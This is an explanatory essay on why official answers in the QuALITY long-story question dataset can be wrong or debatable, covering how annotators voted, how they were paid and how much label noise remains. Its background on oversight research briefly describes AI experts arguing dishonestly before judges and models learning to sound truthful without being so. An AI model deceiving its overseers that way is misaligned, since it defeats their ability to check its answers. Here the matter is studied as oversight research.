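# Wrong and Debatable Official Answers in Multiple-Choice Questions about Long Stories

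## How an official answer to a story question can be wrong or debatable

A reading-comprehension dataset contains texts, questions about them and an answer to each question. Researchers use these datasets to measure how well people and computer programs understand what they read. Most use passages that a person can finish in a few minutes, but *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) has 6,737 questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Three quarters of the questions concern fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Most of that fiction is science fiction, and most of it dates from the 1950s to the 1970s.

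Every QuALITY question has four options. One question asks for a character's greatest fear, and the options are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, or living forever. The dataset records "being lost and alone" as correct. This recorded answer is called the gold label, or official answer. Researchers score every answer against it, so a reader who picks another option gets no credit, even with good reasons.

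A writer reads the story, writes the question and its options, and marks one option as correct. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Other annotators then read the story and answer the question, and the majority's choice becomes the gold label.

Checking a gold label is slow because the checker has to read the story. The untimed validators spent about 50 to 60 minutes reading each text and answering its twenty questions. That is only a few minutes per question, but a person who doubts a single answer still has to read the whole text. One quotation may be enough to prove an answer wrong, but to prove it right the checker has to know that nothing elsewhere in the story contradicts it. At the validators' pace, one reader would need about 320 to 380 hours to go through all 381 texts. Even Pang and colleagues did not read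 the full texts when they sorted 500 of their own questions by the kind of reasoning involved.

### Experiments that need a known answer

QuALITY later became useful for research on scalable oversight, a problem in AI safety. AI systems may come to know things that their human supervisors cannot check, so researchers want methods that let a less informed person get true answers from a better informed and possibly dishonest source.

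In a hidden-passage experiment, researchers let experts read the story but withhold it from the judge, who has to answer the question. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran one at New York University, described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges chose between the gold label and the best distractor, the incorrect option that untimed validators most often named as the most tempting. The judges saw only short excerpts of the story that the experts chose to quote. Fiction suits this design because general knowledge barely helps with an invented plot. In 91% of the debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

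Debate is a protocol in which two experts defend opposing answers before a judge. In Michael and colleagues' version, each expert writes an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then they take turns. A turn can be up to 750 characters long, with up to 250 characters of quotation from the story. The judge asks questions, gives a probability for each answer in every round, and decides when to stop. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, argued that it would favour the truth as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

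In consultancy, one expert, the consultant, argues to a judge for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. The judge can question the consultant but hears from no opponent. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultants' length limits so that a round could contain as much text as a round of debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of a common training method, in which a model learns from human ratings and may learn to sound truthful instead of being truthful if raters cannot tell the difference.

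Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final answer matches the gold label. Researchers use it to compare protocols. If judges are more accurate after debates than after consultancies, having an opponent presumably helped.

These experiments depend on an answer key, which the researchers use to assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, and later to score the judge. If the key is wrong about a question, the debater whom the researchers count as dishonest is telling the truth, and they mark the judge wrong for believing that debater.

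### Five ways a question can fail

Michael and colleagues sorted their judges' mistakes by cause. The causes included questions with a false presupposition, official answers that were plainly wrong, questions that depend on slight differences in meaning, and questions that require large guesses beyond the text. The form for QuALITY's validators had a box for another fault, in which two or more options are equally correct.

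Tessa keeps a relay station on an ice moon. Brandt, a supply pilot, lands with a broken fuel pump and asks whether she can spare one. She tells him she has none. That night, while he sleeps, she carries her only spare out to his ship and fits it. In the morning Brandt finds the engine running and puts it down to luck. "Don't land here again," Tessa tells him. After he leaves, she switches off the landing beacon and sits in the dark, holding a glove he left behind.

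Suppose a question asks who repaired the ship, and the gold label is "Brandt", but a night scene shows Tessa, another of the options, repairing it. This is a gold-label error because the story contradicts the official answer and supports another option, so a careful reader of the whole story would not defend the label. The question's writer may have clicked the wrong option or skimmed the night scene.

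Suppose the question is why Tessa switches off the beacon. The gold label is "She wants no more visitors", and another option is "She is upset that Brandt has left". Her parting words support the gold label and the glove supports the other option, so a reader could defend either from the text. The official answer is a contestable answer, one that a careful reader of the whole story can reasonably reject in favour of another option. Hidden-passage experiments are prone to this problem because the judge's second option is the best distractor, and validators may have found it tempting because it is a reasonable answer.

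The question "Why does Brandt steal the spare pump?" presupposes a theft that never happens. Whether its official answer is wrong or contestable depends on the other options. If one option is "He does not steal it" and the gold label gives a motive for the theft, that is a gold-label error. If all four options give motives, none fits, and the reader can only look for the least bad one. QuALITY's instructions told validators to do this by selecting the option closest to correct. Careful readers may choose different options, and then the official answer is contestable. A real question can also lack a true option for other reasons. Michael and colleagues print a debate about two doctors whose specialties were medicine and surgery, but neither answer option mentioned either specialty.

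A question about how Tessa speaks to Brandt in the morning might have "coldly" as its official answer and "gruffly" among the other options. Two readers can agree on every event in the story and every word she says but still disagree about which adverb fits, which makes the official answer debatable. Small differences in wording don't always make an answer debatable. If the options were "her only spare pump" and "one of her spare pumps", the difference would be just as small, but the story would show which was correct.

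Finally, a question may ask what had happened between Tessa and Brandt before he landed. "They had once been in love" is a decent guess based on the glove, and so is "They had never met", based on the way he asks for help. Nothing in the story decides between them, so either would be contestable as the official answer. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews about annotation work, calls such cases impossible, meaning that the item does not contain enough information to determine an answer. It distinguishes them from cases in which the instructions are unclear.

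Label noise is the share of questions with either a gold-label error or a contestable answer. A dataset's maintainers can fix a gold-label error by marking the right option instead. For a contestable answer, there is usually no better option to mark, so they have to drop the question, rewrite it or accept more than one option.

### Telling errors from reasonable disagreement

Studies of annotation make nearly the same distinction. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes annotation errors, which are labels assigned for invalid reasons, from human label variation, in which people assign different labels to the same item for valid reasons. The paper studies natural language inference, a task in which an annotator reads two statements and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. Four annotators labelled 500 such pairs and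 wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

By this test, 188 of the 500 items had at least one error. Much of the disagreement remained after the annotators withdrew their mistakes, with the average number of different labels per item falling from 1.76 to 1.50. The items came from a pool that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so their error rate cannot be applied to story questions. Errors and valid disagreements looked alike until people gave their reasons, and that finding does apply to story questions.

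Even when annotators explain their labels, the line between a wrong label and a debatable one can shift. One item paired a statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the claim that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator who had labeled this a contradiction later rejected the explanation for that label, which made the label an error. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

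Readers who disagree with a gold label may also be mistaken, so their disagreement is not always evidence against it. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) discusses a sentence in which sunlight turns the auburn of a woman's hair to gold. Annotators may accept a garbled paraphrase, in which the hair becomes golden and "then" the sunlight hits it, because almost all the words match. The paper treats this as probable annotator error and argues that researchers should not assume that all variation reflects valid perspectives. A hurried reader has many more chances to make a mistake when the question is about a 5,000-word story.

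### Why fiction invites contestable answers

Stories often show what a character does and leave readers to infer why. No record outside the story can settle the matter, as one might for a historical event. People often ask about these gaps. In the sample of 500 questions that Pang and colleagues classified, which included some on non-fiction, 31.2% asked for a reason and 27.8% called for interpretation or depended on symbolism. Only 2.4% asked about a location and 2.2% about a number. (A question could belong to several categories.) These proportions partly reflect the instructions, which offered question writers a list of themes for difficult questions, including characters' feelings and motivations, the lesson of a passage, and what would have happened if a character had chosen differently.

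The length limit is a smaller problem. About 40% of the Gutenberg texts were much longer in the original, and Pang and colleagues cut them off at a reasonable stopping point. The answer to a question about where a plot is heading may therefore be in the missing pages, which neither the question writer nor the validators saw.

*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes ambiguity and vagueness as usually a feature of what literary scholars study, not a defect in the measurement. A sentence is ambiguous when it means different things to different people, and vague when it is unclear what precise meaning anyone could give it. Tessa's beacon is a case of ambiguity, and the choice between "coldly" and "gruffly" is closer to vagueness. The annotators in that study were fairly similar to one another but still disagreed substantially about the emotions in a text, so a more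 uniform panel of validators would probably not prevent debatable answers to questions about tone.

In *The Hermeneutic Profit of Annotation*, Gius and Jacke accept that literary texts can generally have various meanings, but deny that a reader may attribute just any meaning to a text. They want scholars to review whether a disagreement rests on adequate reasons, such as an ambiguity in the text. Likewise, a reader who rejects a contestable gold label should be able to show where the story allows another answer.

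### Textual support and the writer's intention

The correct answer can be defined as the option that the text supports best or as the option that the question writer had in mind. The two definitions pick out the same option for most questions but give different results for flawed ones. If the writer misread the night scene and believed that Brandt repaired his own ship, then "Brandt" is correct by the writer's intention but not by the text. In the question about the beacon, the text leaves a tie that the writer's intention breaks, but a reader can only guess which option the writer intended. The definition of a gold-label error relies on the text, because otherwise a writer's misreading could never count as one.

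Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, describe a related choice between descriptive annotation, which invites annotators to give their own views, and prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one view set out in guidelines. In their experiment, 60 people in three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. The group that reported personal feelings reached 0.20, and the group that applied detailed guidelines reached 0.78. The third group had to decide whether posts met the criteria for hate speech but received only a short definition. It reached 0.15, so asking for one right answer did not improve agreement without detailed guidelines.

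QuALITY requires one right answer per question and has no manual for inferring a character's motives, but its validators still agreed well. Their median Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale, was 0.71. A story evidently leaves readers far less room to disagree than the word "hateful" does. The validators also earned a bonus for matching the majority, so they had a reason to predict what other readers would choose.

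Michael and colleagues openly used the question writer's intention as the standard for a correct answer. They told judges to work out which option the writer had marked as correct, and they explained to everyone how the dataset was made. Under this standard, even a badly flawed question has an answer to find, but judges are also rewarded for guessing about the writer. Before reading any argument, one judge leaned slightly towards an option because it seemed too clever for the writer to have invented as a distractor, and it was the official answer. Michael and colleagues point out that an AI system answering a real user's question would have no marked option to guess at, and would have to use the user's situation and reasons for asking to settle any ambiguity.

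## How QuALITY used annotators' votes to set answers and drop questions

Judges in the 2023 debates had to work out which option the question's writer had marked as correct. In QuALITY that option is usually the gold label, but the validators could outvote the writer. Their votes also decided which questions stayed in the dataset. Pang and colleagues collected 7,620 questions and kept 6,737. The gold label differs from the writer's answer on 274 of the 7,620, or about 4%.

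### Writers and validators

Pang and colleagues advertised for question writers on Upwork, a freelancing site, and gave 37 of the 169 applicants a paid trial. In the trial, each applicant studied ten sample questions with comments on what made them good or bad, then wrote ten questions about a new passage. Three of the researchers checked whether the marked answers were correct, whether the questions were answerable and unambiguous, and whether they needed more than a few sentences of context. The team hired 22 people, and from then on validators checked the answers.

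Two writers worked on each text and wrote ten questions apiece, so all 381 texts started with twenty questions. A writer earned $12.50 per text, plus a $1.20 bonus for each question that met three conditions: most untimed validators chose the writer's answer, most of them called the question answerable and unambiguous, and most speed validators got it wrong. On average, 42% of a writer's questions earned the bonus. A question about a character's hidden motive can earn it, because a hurried reader may miss the motive and a careful reader may find it, but such a question can also turn out to be debatable, and then the writer loses the bonus if the validators notice.

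The validators came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Of the 148 people who took the entry test, 45 passed. The test had ten questions about a passage of roughly 3,000 words, and two of the ten were ambiguous on purpose. Candidates had to spot at least one of those two, answer all but one of the clear questions correctly, and recognise at least half of the clear questions as clear. Pang and colleagues had written or reviewed all ten questions, but later found that a third was ambiguous by accident and left it out of the scoring.

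### Speed validation and untimed validation

Five speed validators answered each question. They could read the question and options for as long as they liked, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose. A blank counted as a wrong answer. If at least three of the five were wrong, the question went into QuALITY-HARD. Speed validators' answers did not affect whether a question stayed in the dataset or what its gold label was. The validators also improved with practice, from 39.5% correct in the first round to 58.4% in the last, so a question was more likely to count as hard early in the project than an equally difficult one later.

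Untimed validators read the whole text and answered all twenty questions about it. After each question, they said whether it was answerable and unambiguous, how much of the text a reader needed to answer it, and which of the options they rejected was the best distractor. Pang and colleagues collected three sets of answers for each story in the training set and five for each story in the development and test sets, which researchers use to evaluate models.

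### Counting the votes

QuALITY kept a question only if it passed two votes. In the answer vote, one option needed more than half of the votes from the writer and validators combined. In the ambiguity vote, more than half of the validators had to call the question answerable and unambiguous. The table shows the result of the answer vote for different splits.

| Validators | How the validators vote | Top option's votes, including the writer's | Result |
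|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All for the writer's option | 4 of 4 | Kept |
| 3 | 2 for the writer's option, 1 for another | 3 of 4 | Kept despite a dissenter |
| 3 | 1 for the writer's option, 2 for another | 2 of 4, a tie | Dropped |
| 3 | 1 each for three options, including the writer's | 2 of 4 | Dropped |
| 3 | 2 for one rival option, 1 for a different rival | 2 of 4 | Dropped |
| 3 | All for the same rival option | 3 of 4 | Kept, writer overruled |
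| 5 | 3 for the writer's option, 2 for others | 4 of 6 | Kept despite two dissenters |
| 5 | 2 for the writer's option, 3 for another | 3 of 6, a tie | Dropped |
| 5 | 2 for the writer's option, 2 for another, 1 for a third | 3 of 6 | Dropped |
| 5 | 1 for the writer's option, 4 for another | 4 of 6 | Kept, writer overruled |

Suppose the writer of the question about who repaired the ship misread the night scene and marked "Brandt". If all three validators choose "Tessa", they outvote the writer three to one and "Tessa" becomes the gold label. If one validator skimmed the scene and also picks "Brandt", the vote is tied and QuALITY drops the question. If two validators skimmed it and pick "Brandt", that answer wins three to one. The gold label is then wrong, and the only sign of the error is one validator's vote for "Tessa".

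Pang and colleagues explain in a footnote that they followed the method used for MNLI, an earlier dataset of sentence pairs, but made it more conservative by never letting the writer's vote break a tie. The patterns above fit that description. When three validators choose three different options, the writer's vote can give one option two votes out of four, which isn't enough to set the answer. When five validators split two, two and one, it can give an option three votes out of six, which isn't enough either. But the writer's vote can stop a narrow majority of validators, either two out of three or three out of five, from setting the answer.

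The notes that Pang and colleagues released with the data also define the gold label as the majority choice of the validators and the writer together, but they keep a question only if more than half of the validators alone chose that label. Pang and colleagues used the same wording in their conference slides, where the requirement is at least three validators out of five. The paper requires the gold label to have strictly more than 50% of the combined votes. With three or five validators, any question that meets the paper's condition also meets the one in the notes, because three votes out of four must include at least two of the three validators, and four out of six must include at least three of the five. Someone who read only the notes might still think that "Tessa" survives when three of five validators choose it and the other two and the writer choose "Brandt", but the paper's condition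 rules this out because the combined vote is tied.

The condition on validators does matter for panels of other sizes, which a few stories may have because Pang and colleagues kept extra votes for them. If four validators split evenly, the writer's vote would break the tie by giving one side three votes out of five, a strict majority. The condition prevents this by also requiring more than half of the validators to agree.

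Pang and colleagues counted the votes on the answer and on ambiguity separately, so the majority that chose the answer could differ from the majority that approved the question. Suppose two of three validators choose the writer's option, but one of them also ticks "two or more answer choices are equally correct". The third chooses a different option but calls the question unambiguous. The question passes both votes, even though only one validator both chose the gold label and thought the question was sound. A question could also pass a panel of five with only one such validator. These cases are probably rare, because individual validators called the surviving questions unambiguous 92.8% of the time in QuALITY-HARD and 95.1% of the time in the easier half.

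### Which faults the votes can catch

The answer vote works well against a writer's slip, since careful readers will usually all choose the same better option, but less well against contestable answers. Suppose that, on the question of why Tessa switches off the beacon, half of careful readers favour the writer's option and half favour the same rival, and that validators choose independently. With three validators, the writer's option becomes the gold label 50% of the time, the rival does so 12.5% of the time, and the question is dropped 37.5% of the time. With five validators, the question is dropped only 31.25% of the time. A larger panel therefore keeps slightly more of these evenly split questions, because the rival can now win without every validator choosing it.

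The ambiguity vote should remove some of what is left, but it depends on validators noticing both readings. If one validator thinks only about the glove and another only about Tessa's parting words, they will disagree on the answer, but neither will have a reason to report that two options are equally correct. Some later experimenters dealt with such disagreement more directly by keeping only questions on which the validators were unanimous.

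*SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions that can have several correct options, gives some idea of what an ambiguity vote can miss. Its creators had five annotators rate how clearly each question was written and kept only the questions with high ratings. They then paid experienced annotators to check the answers to the remaining 1,650 questions. At least two people reviewed each question independently, and a third settled disagreements. This check removed another 47 questions for ambiguity or disagreement and 46 for other quality problems. The rate may not carry over to QuALITY, because SATA-BENCH's questions are not about long stories and QuALITY's validators read the passage and answered each question before judging it. But Pang and colleagues did not have an expert check the surviving answers afterwards.

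The two votes removed 883 questions, or 11.6%. Pang and colleagues don't report how many failed each vote. A smaller share of questions survived in the training set (2,523 of 3,000, or 84.1%) than in the development set (2,086 of 2,300, or 90.7%) or the test set (2,128 of 2,320, or 91.7%). This is partly because training questions had three validators instead of five. If each validator independently has a 91% chance of choosing the right answer to a clear question that the writer also got right, the question fails the answer vote about 2.3% of the time with three validators and 0.6% with five, which explains only about a quarter of the gap. Pang and colleagues also minimized the overlap in writers between the sets, so the training questions may have been worse.

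### How much the validators agreed

Krippendorff's alpha, on which QuALITY's validators reached a median of 0.71, corrects for chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if people's answers had nothing to do with the questions. Pang and colleagues calculated alpha separately for each text's comprehension questions. If validators use the four options about equally often, two random answers will differ 75% of the time. An alpha of 0.71 then means that two validators differ on about 22% of questions (0.29 × 75%) and agree on the other 78%.

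Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes Krippendorff as saying that researchers customarily require an alpha of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit for tentative conclusions. By that standard, QuALITY's validators agreed moderately well. However, alpha measures how well one validator's answers could replace another's, and a vote among several people is usually more consistent than one person's answer.

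Individual validators chose the gold label 91.2% of the time. This is higher than 78% partly because a validator who chose the winning answer counts as agreeing with the label even if one or two others dissented. Each validator's own answer also helped to decide the vote. In the training set it was one of four votes, so a validator who was wrong could help to make the wrong answer official and then count as having agreed with it. To estimate human accuracy, Pang and colleagues used new annotators whose votes didn't help to set the labels.

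After Pang and colleagues merged the two kinds of "no", 92.6% of individual responses matched the majority on whether a question was answerable and unambiguous. This is weak evidence that validators could recognise the same faults. In a handbook chapter on agreement, Artstein describes a search for gene-renaming sequences, which make up about 200 of more than 19,000 tokens in a text. Two annotators who marked completely different sets of 200 would still agree that 98% of the tokens were not gene renamings. QuALITY has a milder form of this problem. Most validators must have said yes to each of the 88.4% of questions that survived, so someone who always said yes without reading anything would have matched the majority on at least 88.4% of questions. Pang and colleagues point out that alpha is less useful for a question with such lopsided answers, and they don't report it.

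Validators agreed much less about the best distractor, with a median alpha of 0.21. Pang and colleagues expected this because the choice of the most tempting wrong answer is partly subjective. This low agreement matters for hidden-passage experiments because the best distractor shown to the judge may have won by a single vote.

The agreement on answers is more impressive given that 27.8% of the sampled questions required interpretation or depended on symbolism. Examples include "What is the tone like throughout the story?" and "What will happen next to Jery?" Such questions were only a little more common in the hard half of the sample (76 of 251) than in the easy half (63 of 249). So for many of them, a majority of validators chose the same option and said it was the single most correct one. Some of that agreement may come from how Pang and colleagues paid and managed the validators.

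### Bonuses for matching the majority

An untimed validator earned $6.50 per story, plus 50 cents for each question where both their answer and their response to the ambiguity question matched the majority. The average bonus was $8.13, more than half of a validator's pay.

In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) use game theory to show that paying players for agreement draws out their common knowledge, which may be less than what each of them knows. For example, a player who recognises a woodcock in a picture may type "bird" in case the other player doesn't know the species.

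Paying players for agreement can even lead both to give a false answer. In one of Waggoner and Chen's examples, two players, here called Amanda and Ben, have to say whether a hidden symbol is a star or a triangle, and they earn money only if they agree. The symbol is a triangle 60% of the time. Amanda always knows which it is. Ben is certain in 25% of cases, all of them triangles, and otherwise leans slightly towards a star. When Amanda sees a triangle, she calculates a 58% chance that Ben is unsure and will say "star", so she says "star" too. Ben can work this out, so he says "star" even when he is certain that it is a triangle. As a result, they always agree on "star", which is wrong 60% of the time.

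Amanda is like a validator who noticed a subtle clue and suspects that most people missed it. The bonus gives this validator a reason to choose the obvious reading even if it is wrong. Most questions also get a majority of yes votes on the ambiguity question, so a validator who doubts one is more likely to be paid for ticking yes. In the first round, Pang and colleagues paid 40 cents for matching answers alone. They raised the amount and added the ambiguity question after looking at the results and hearing from workers.

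There is still a good case for the bonus. Validators could not see one another's answers, and the easiest way to predict what careful readers will choose is usually to read carefully. Without a bonus, a validator could have clicked at random and earned the same amount. When no answer won a majority, Pang and colleagues counted every validator's answer as correct, so nobody lost money over a divided question. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested several ways of motivating online workers to analyse content. Workers were more accurate when they had a financial incentive and had to think about their peers' responses, while most other methods had weak effects. The bonus probably made validators more accurate on ordinary questions, but Waggoner and Chen's worry applies to the minority of questions where a careful reader expects to be outvoted.

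Paying validators for matching an expert's answers would have avoided the problem. Two of QuALITY's creators had worked on a project that did this, *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data* (2021). Experts labelled 10% of the items in its validation task, and workers earned bonuses for getting those right and lost access to the task if they scored below 50% on them. For QuALITY, an expert would have had to read a whole story to label a single item reliably. Pang and colleagues did include their own test questions in speed validation, but they designed them so that a reader could find the answer in 45 seconds.

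### Choosing the closest option

Validators who could not tell which option was correct had to pick the closest one, so a vote for the gold label may reflect a firm conclusion or a reluctant choice among bad options, and the vote count does not distinguish the two. The earlier project had given its validators an extra option, "Invalid question / No answer", which they could choose if they thought nothing fit.

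QuALITY's validators could instead object through the ambiguity question, but the form had no box for a question whose options are all false. It offered "Yes, there is a single answer choice that is the most correct" and two kinds of no, one for equally correct options and one for questions that were unclear or unrelated to the passage. A validator asked why Brandt steals the spare pump could decide that one of the four invented motives was less absurd than the rest, choose it and truthfully tick yes.

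Writers sometimes phrase a correct option clumsily, and the instruction keeps validators from rejecting good questions for that reason. Recording the answer separately from the complaint also lets researchers see which option a doubtful validator leaned towards. But if most validators choose the same option only because it is the least bad, it becomes an official answer like any other.

### Replacing and removing validators

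If a validator disagreed with the writers on at least eight of a story's twenty questions (40%), Pang and colleagues automatically sent the story to someone else and replaced the data. They assumed that the validator had misunderstood something crucial or made too little effort. That is reasonable in most cases, because a validator who agrees with the labels 91% of the time would differ on about two questions out of twenty, while someone guessing at random would differ on about fifteen.

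The rule fails when the writer misunderstood the story. Suppose that one of a story's two writers thinks the narrator is dead when he is only asleep, and so marks the wrong answer as correct on eight of ten questions. A validator who reads the story correctly will disagree with all eight and be replaced. If the replacement makes the same mistake as the writer, those votes stay and the wrong answers become official. Ten texts still failed the 40% test after several attempts. Pang and colleagues suspected that a writer had misread the passage and written several ambiguous questions, so they kept every validator's answers for those texts. This protects a story when one careful reader after another disagrees with the writer, but not when the second or third validator happens to agree.

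Validators also had to choose the gold label at least 75% of the time in each round. Pang and colleagues removed 11 people for low accuracy, most of them after the first or second round. They discarded all of a removed validator's answers from that round, collected new ones and recalculated the gold labels. The procedure is somewhat circular, since they calculated the labels from the votes and then used the labels to decide whose votes counted. Removing people who disagree will raise agreement among those who remain, even if the people removed were right.

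Still, the threshold is lenient enough that honest disagreement alone would rarely get a validator removed. Someone with unusual but defensible views on one question in ten, who made mistakes on another one in ten, would still score around 80%. Pang and colleagues also left stories they judged ambiguous or especially difficult out of the calculation. Other research supports screening. *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies* (Mitra and colleagues, 2015) found that testing workers' aptitude in advance and giving them basic training improved their annotations. They improved whether the researchers defined a correct answer as the most common one or as an expert's, so at least in that study higher agreement came with better answers. QuALITY's entry test is the same kind of measure, but removing people later for disagreeing with the majority is different and could discourage the remaining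 validators from dissenting.

### What a later researcher can check

For the training and development sets, Pang and colleagues released the writer's label and every validator's vote alongside each gold label. The files also include each validator's response to the ambiguity question, estimate of how much context was necessary and choice of best distractor, as well as the five speed answers. Researchers can use anonymous identification numbers to follow one validator or writer across stories. They can also find the questions on which a validator dissented or the writer lost the vote, and reread those stories first. To check whether Pang and colleagues dropped ties as the paper describes, they could search for kept questions on which a bare majority of validators outvoted the writer.

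QuALITY's creators kept the test set's votes private and left the questions that failed validation out of the released files, so nobody outside the project can check whether the 883 dropped questions should have been dropped. The copy distributed through the machine-learning library TensorFlow includes the official answers but not the individual validators' votes, so anyone who wants to use those votes to filter out doubtful questions needs the original files.

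## How many doubtful answers remain after filtering

To estimate how well people do on QuALITY, Pang and colleagues randomly chose 20 texts, with 367 questions that survived filtering, and had three annotators answer each question. None of the annotators had worked on that text before, though they may have validated others. The majority's answer matched the gold label on 93.5% of all the questions, 97.0% of those in the easier half of the dataset, and 89.1% of those in QuALITY-HARD.

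Only one set of whole numbers fits all three percentages. The new readers did not match the gold label on 24 of the 367 questions: 18 of the 165 from QuALITY-HARD and 6 of the other 202. The sample had a slightly smaller share of hard questions than QuALITY as a whole, where half are hard. At the same rates, the whole dataset would have 6.9% mismatches instead of 6.5%.

The sample was also small. If the 367 questions were a simple random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the mismatch rate would be about 4% to 10%. The real uncertainty is greater because the questions came from only 20 texts, and one confusing story could account for several of the 24 mismatches.

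### Why 6.5% is not an error rate

When the new readers disagree with a gold label, the readers may be wrong. Individual validators differed from the gold label about 9% of the time. If each of three readers independently had a 9% chance of a mistake on every question, at least two would be wrong on 2.3% of questions, or about 8 out of 367. The number rises if mistakes are more common on hard questions. For example, error rates of 15% in QuALITY-HARD and 4% elsewhere still average about 9% but would produce about 11 mismatches. Reader mistakes could therefore explain between a third and a half of the 24 mismatches. This estimate is rough because the 9% includes some validators who were right when the label was wrong.

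When a new person's answer differs from the official one, someone has to check the source to find out who was mistaken. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes such a check on 1,000 short factual questions. The new person's answers seemed wrong on 56 of them, but only 28 of those revealed a real problem with the data. Pang and colleagues did not report rereading the stories to sort their own mismatches.

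Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, either. Suppose careful readers split evenly over why Tessa switches off the beacon. The majority of three new readers will then choose the gold label half the time, so for every question like this among the 24 mismatches, there is probably another among the 343 matches. The new readers could also have repeated a mistake that the writer and the validators made, such as skimming the night scene and concluding that Brandt repaired his own ship. The true share of label noise could therefore be lower or higher than 6.5%.

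The new readers rarely complained about the questions, marking 98.5% as answerable and unambiguous. This figure is probably a share of their 1,101 individual responses, since no whole number of questions out of 367 rounds to 98.5%. If so, they made only 16 or 17 complaints. But at least two of the three readers must have rejected the gold label on each of the 24 mismatched questions, which makes at least 48 dissenting answers. Even if every complaint was about one of these questions, at least 31 of the dissenting answers came from readers who thought the question had a single best answer but chose a different one from the gold label.

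### Why hard questions collect doubtful labels

Three quarters of the mismatches were in QuALITY-HARD, although it supplied only 45% of the sample. Careful readers presumably make more mistakes on hard questions, but Pang and colleagues' method of identifying hard questions would also have selected questions with wrong labels, even if careful readers made no mistakes.

Suppose the gold label for who repaired the ship is wrongly "Brandt". A speed validator who happens to find the night scene will choose "Tessa", and that answer will count as a failure. If most of the five speed validators fail, the question goes into QuALITY-HARD because its label is wrong.

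Bayes' rule shows how strong this effect could be:

P(wrong label | HARD) = P(HARD | wrong label) × P(wrong label) / P(HARD)

QuALITY-HARD contains 49.9% of all questions. Suppose that 3% of all labels are wrong because of slips like a misplaced click. Overall, speed validators chose the correct answer 48.2% of the time, about what would happen if they found the answer 31% of the time and otherwise guessed among the four options. They would then match a wrong label only by guessing, about 17% of the time. At least three of five would therefore miss it 96% of the time, which would put the question in QuALITY-HARD. Bayes' rule gives 0.96 × 0.03 / 0.499, so 5.8% of the labels in QuALITY-HARD would be wrong, compared with 0.2% in the easier half.

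Other faults behave differently. The table assumes in each row that the fault affects 3% of all questions.

| Fault | Chance that a speed validator chooses the gold label | Chance of entering QuALITY-HARD | Share of QuALITY-HARD affected | Share of the easier half affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong because of a slip | 17% | 96% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Readers who find the evidence split evenly between two answers | 33% | 80% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
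| The label follows an obvious misreading | 60% | 32% | 1.9% | 4.1% |

In the last row, hurried readers make the same misreading as the writer and the validators. They choose the gold label, so the question seems easy. A researcher who avoids QuALITY-HARD would therefore avoid most slips but might end up with more of these shared misreadings. The 60% is only an assumption, but any wrong label that attracts most hurried readers will tend to end up in the easier half.

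Selection can't explain the whole difference in the fresh readers' results. Since QuALITY-HARD is half of the dataset, a fault can be at most twice as common there as it is overall. More importantly, both genuine difficulty and doubtful labels would raise the mismatch rate in QuALITY-HARD, and the study gives no way to separate them. The original validators' complaints are slightly more direct evidence. They objected to hard questions about 1.5 times as often as to easier ones, while the mismatch rate was more than three times as high (10.9% against 3.0%). But the fresh readers' responses suggest that people often don't complain about questions they disagree on.

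### What the unanimity filter should remove

A researcher who wants cleaner labels can apply a unanimity filter, which keeps a question only if every untimed validator chose the gold label. This would remove almost every wrong label if validators made their mistakes independently.

Suppose that writers mark the wrong option on 4% of questions and that each validator has a 9% chance of being wrong. These are roughly the rates at which Pang and colleagues found writers and validators differing from the gold label. For a writer's wrong label to survive with three validators, all three have to be wrong as well. About 75% of all questions (0.91³) would pass the filter, so the share of survivors with such a label would be

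0.04 × 0.09³ / 0.91³ ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. This is a generous estimate because it assumes that all three validators choose the writer's wrong option and not one of the other two. QuALITY has fewer than 7,000 questions, so it would probably contain no wrong labels of this kind after filtering.

A wrong label can also survive when the writer is right but all three validators choose the same wrong option. They outvote the writer, and the question passes the filter because the validators agree unanimously. If validators who make mistakes always choose the same tempting option, this adds about 93 wrong labels per 100,000, bringing the total to roughly 1 in 1,000. Researchers can prevent this by also requiring the writer's label to match the gold label.

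Later readers who went back to the stories, including the debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment, disputed a few per cent of the official answers. That is hundreds of times more than 4 in 100,000 and tens of times more than 1 in 1,000. The most likely explanation is that some questions mislead many people in the same way, so validators' mistakes are not independent. If 70% of careful readers would make a particular mistake, three validators will all make it 34% of the time, whereas three validators with independent 9% error rates will all be wrong on the same question only 0.07% of the time.

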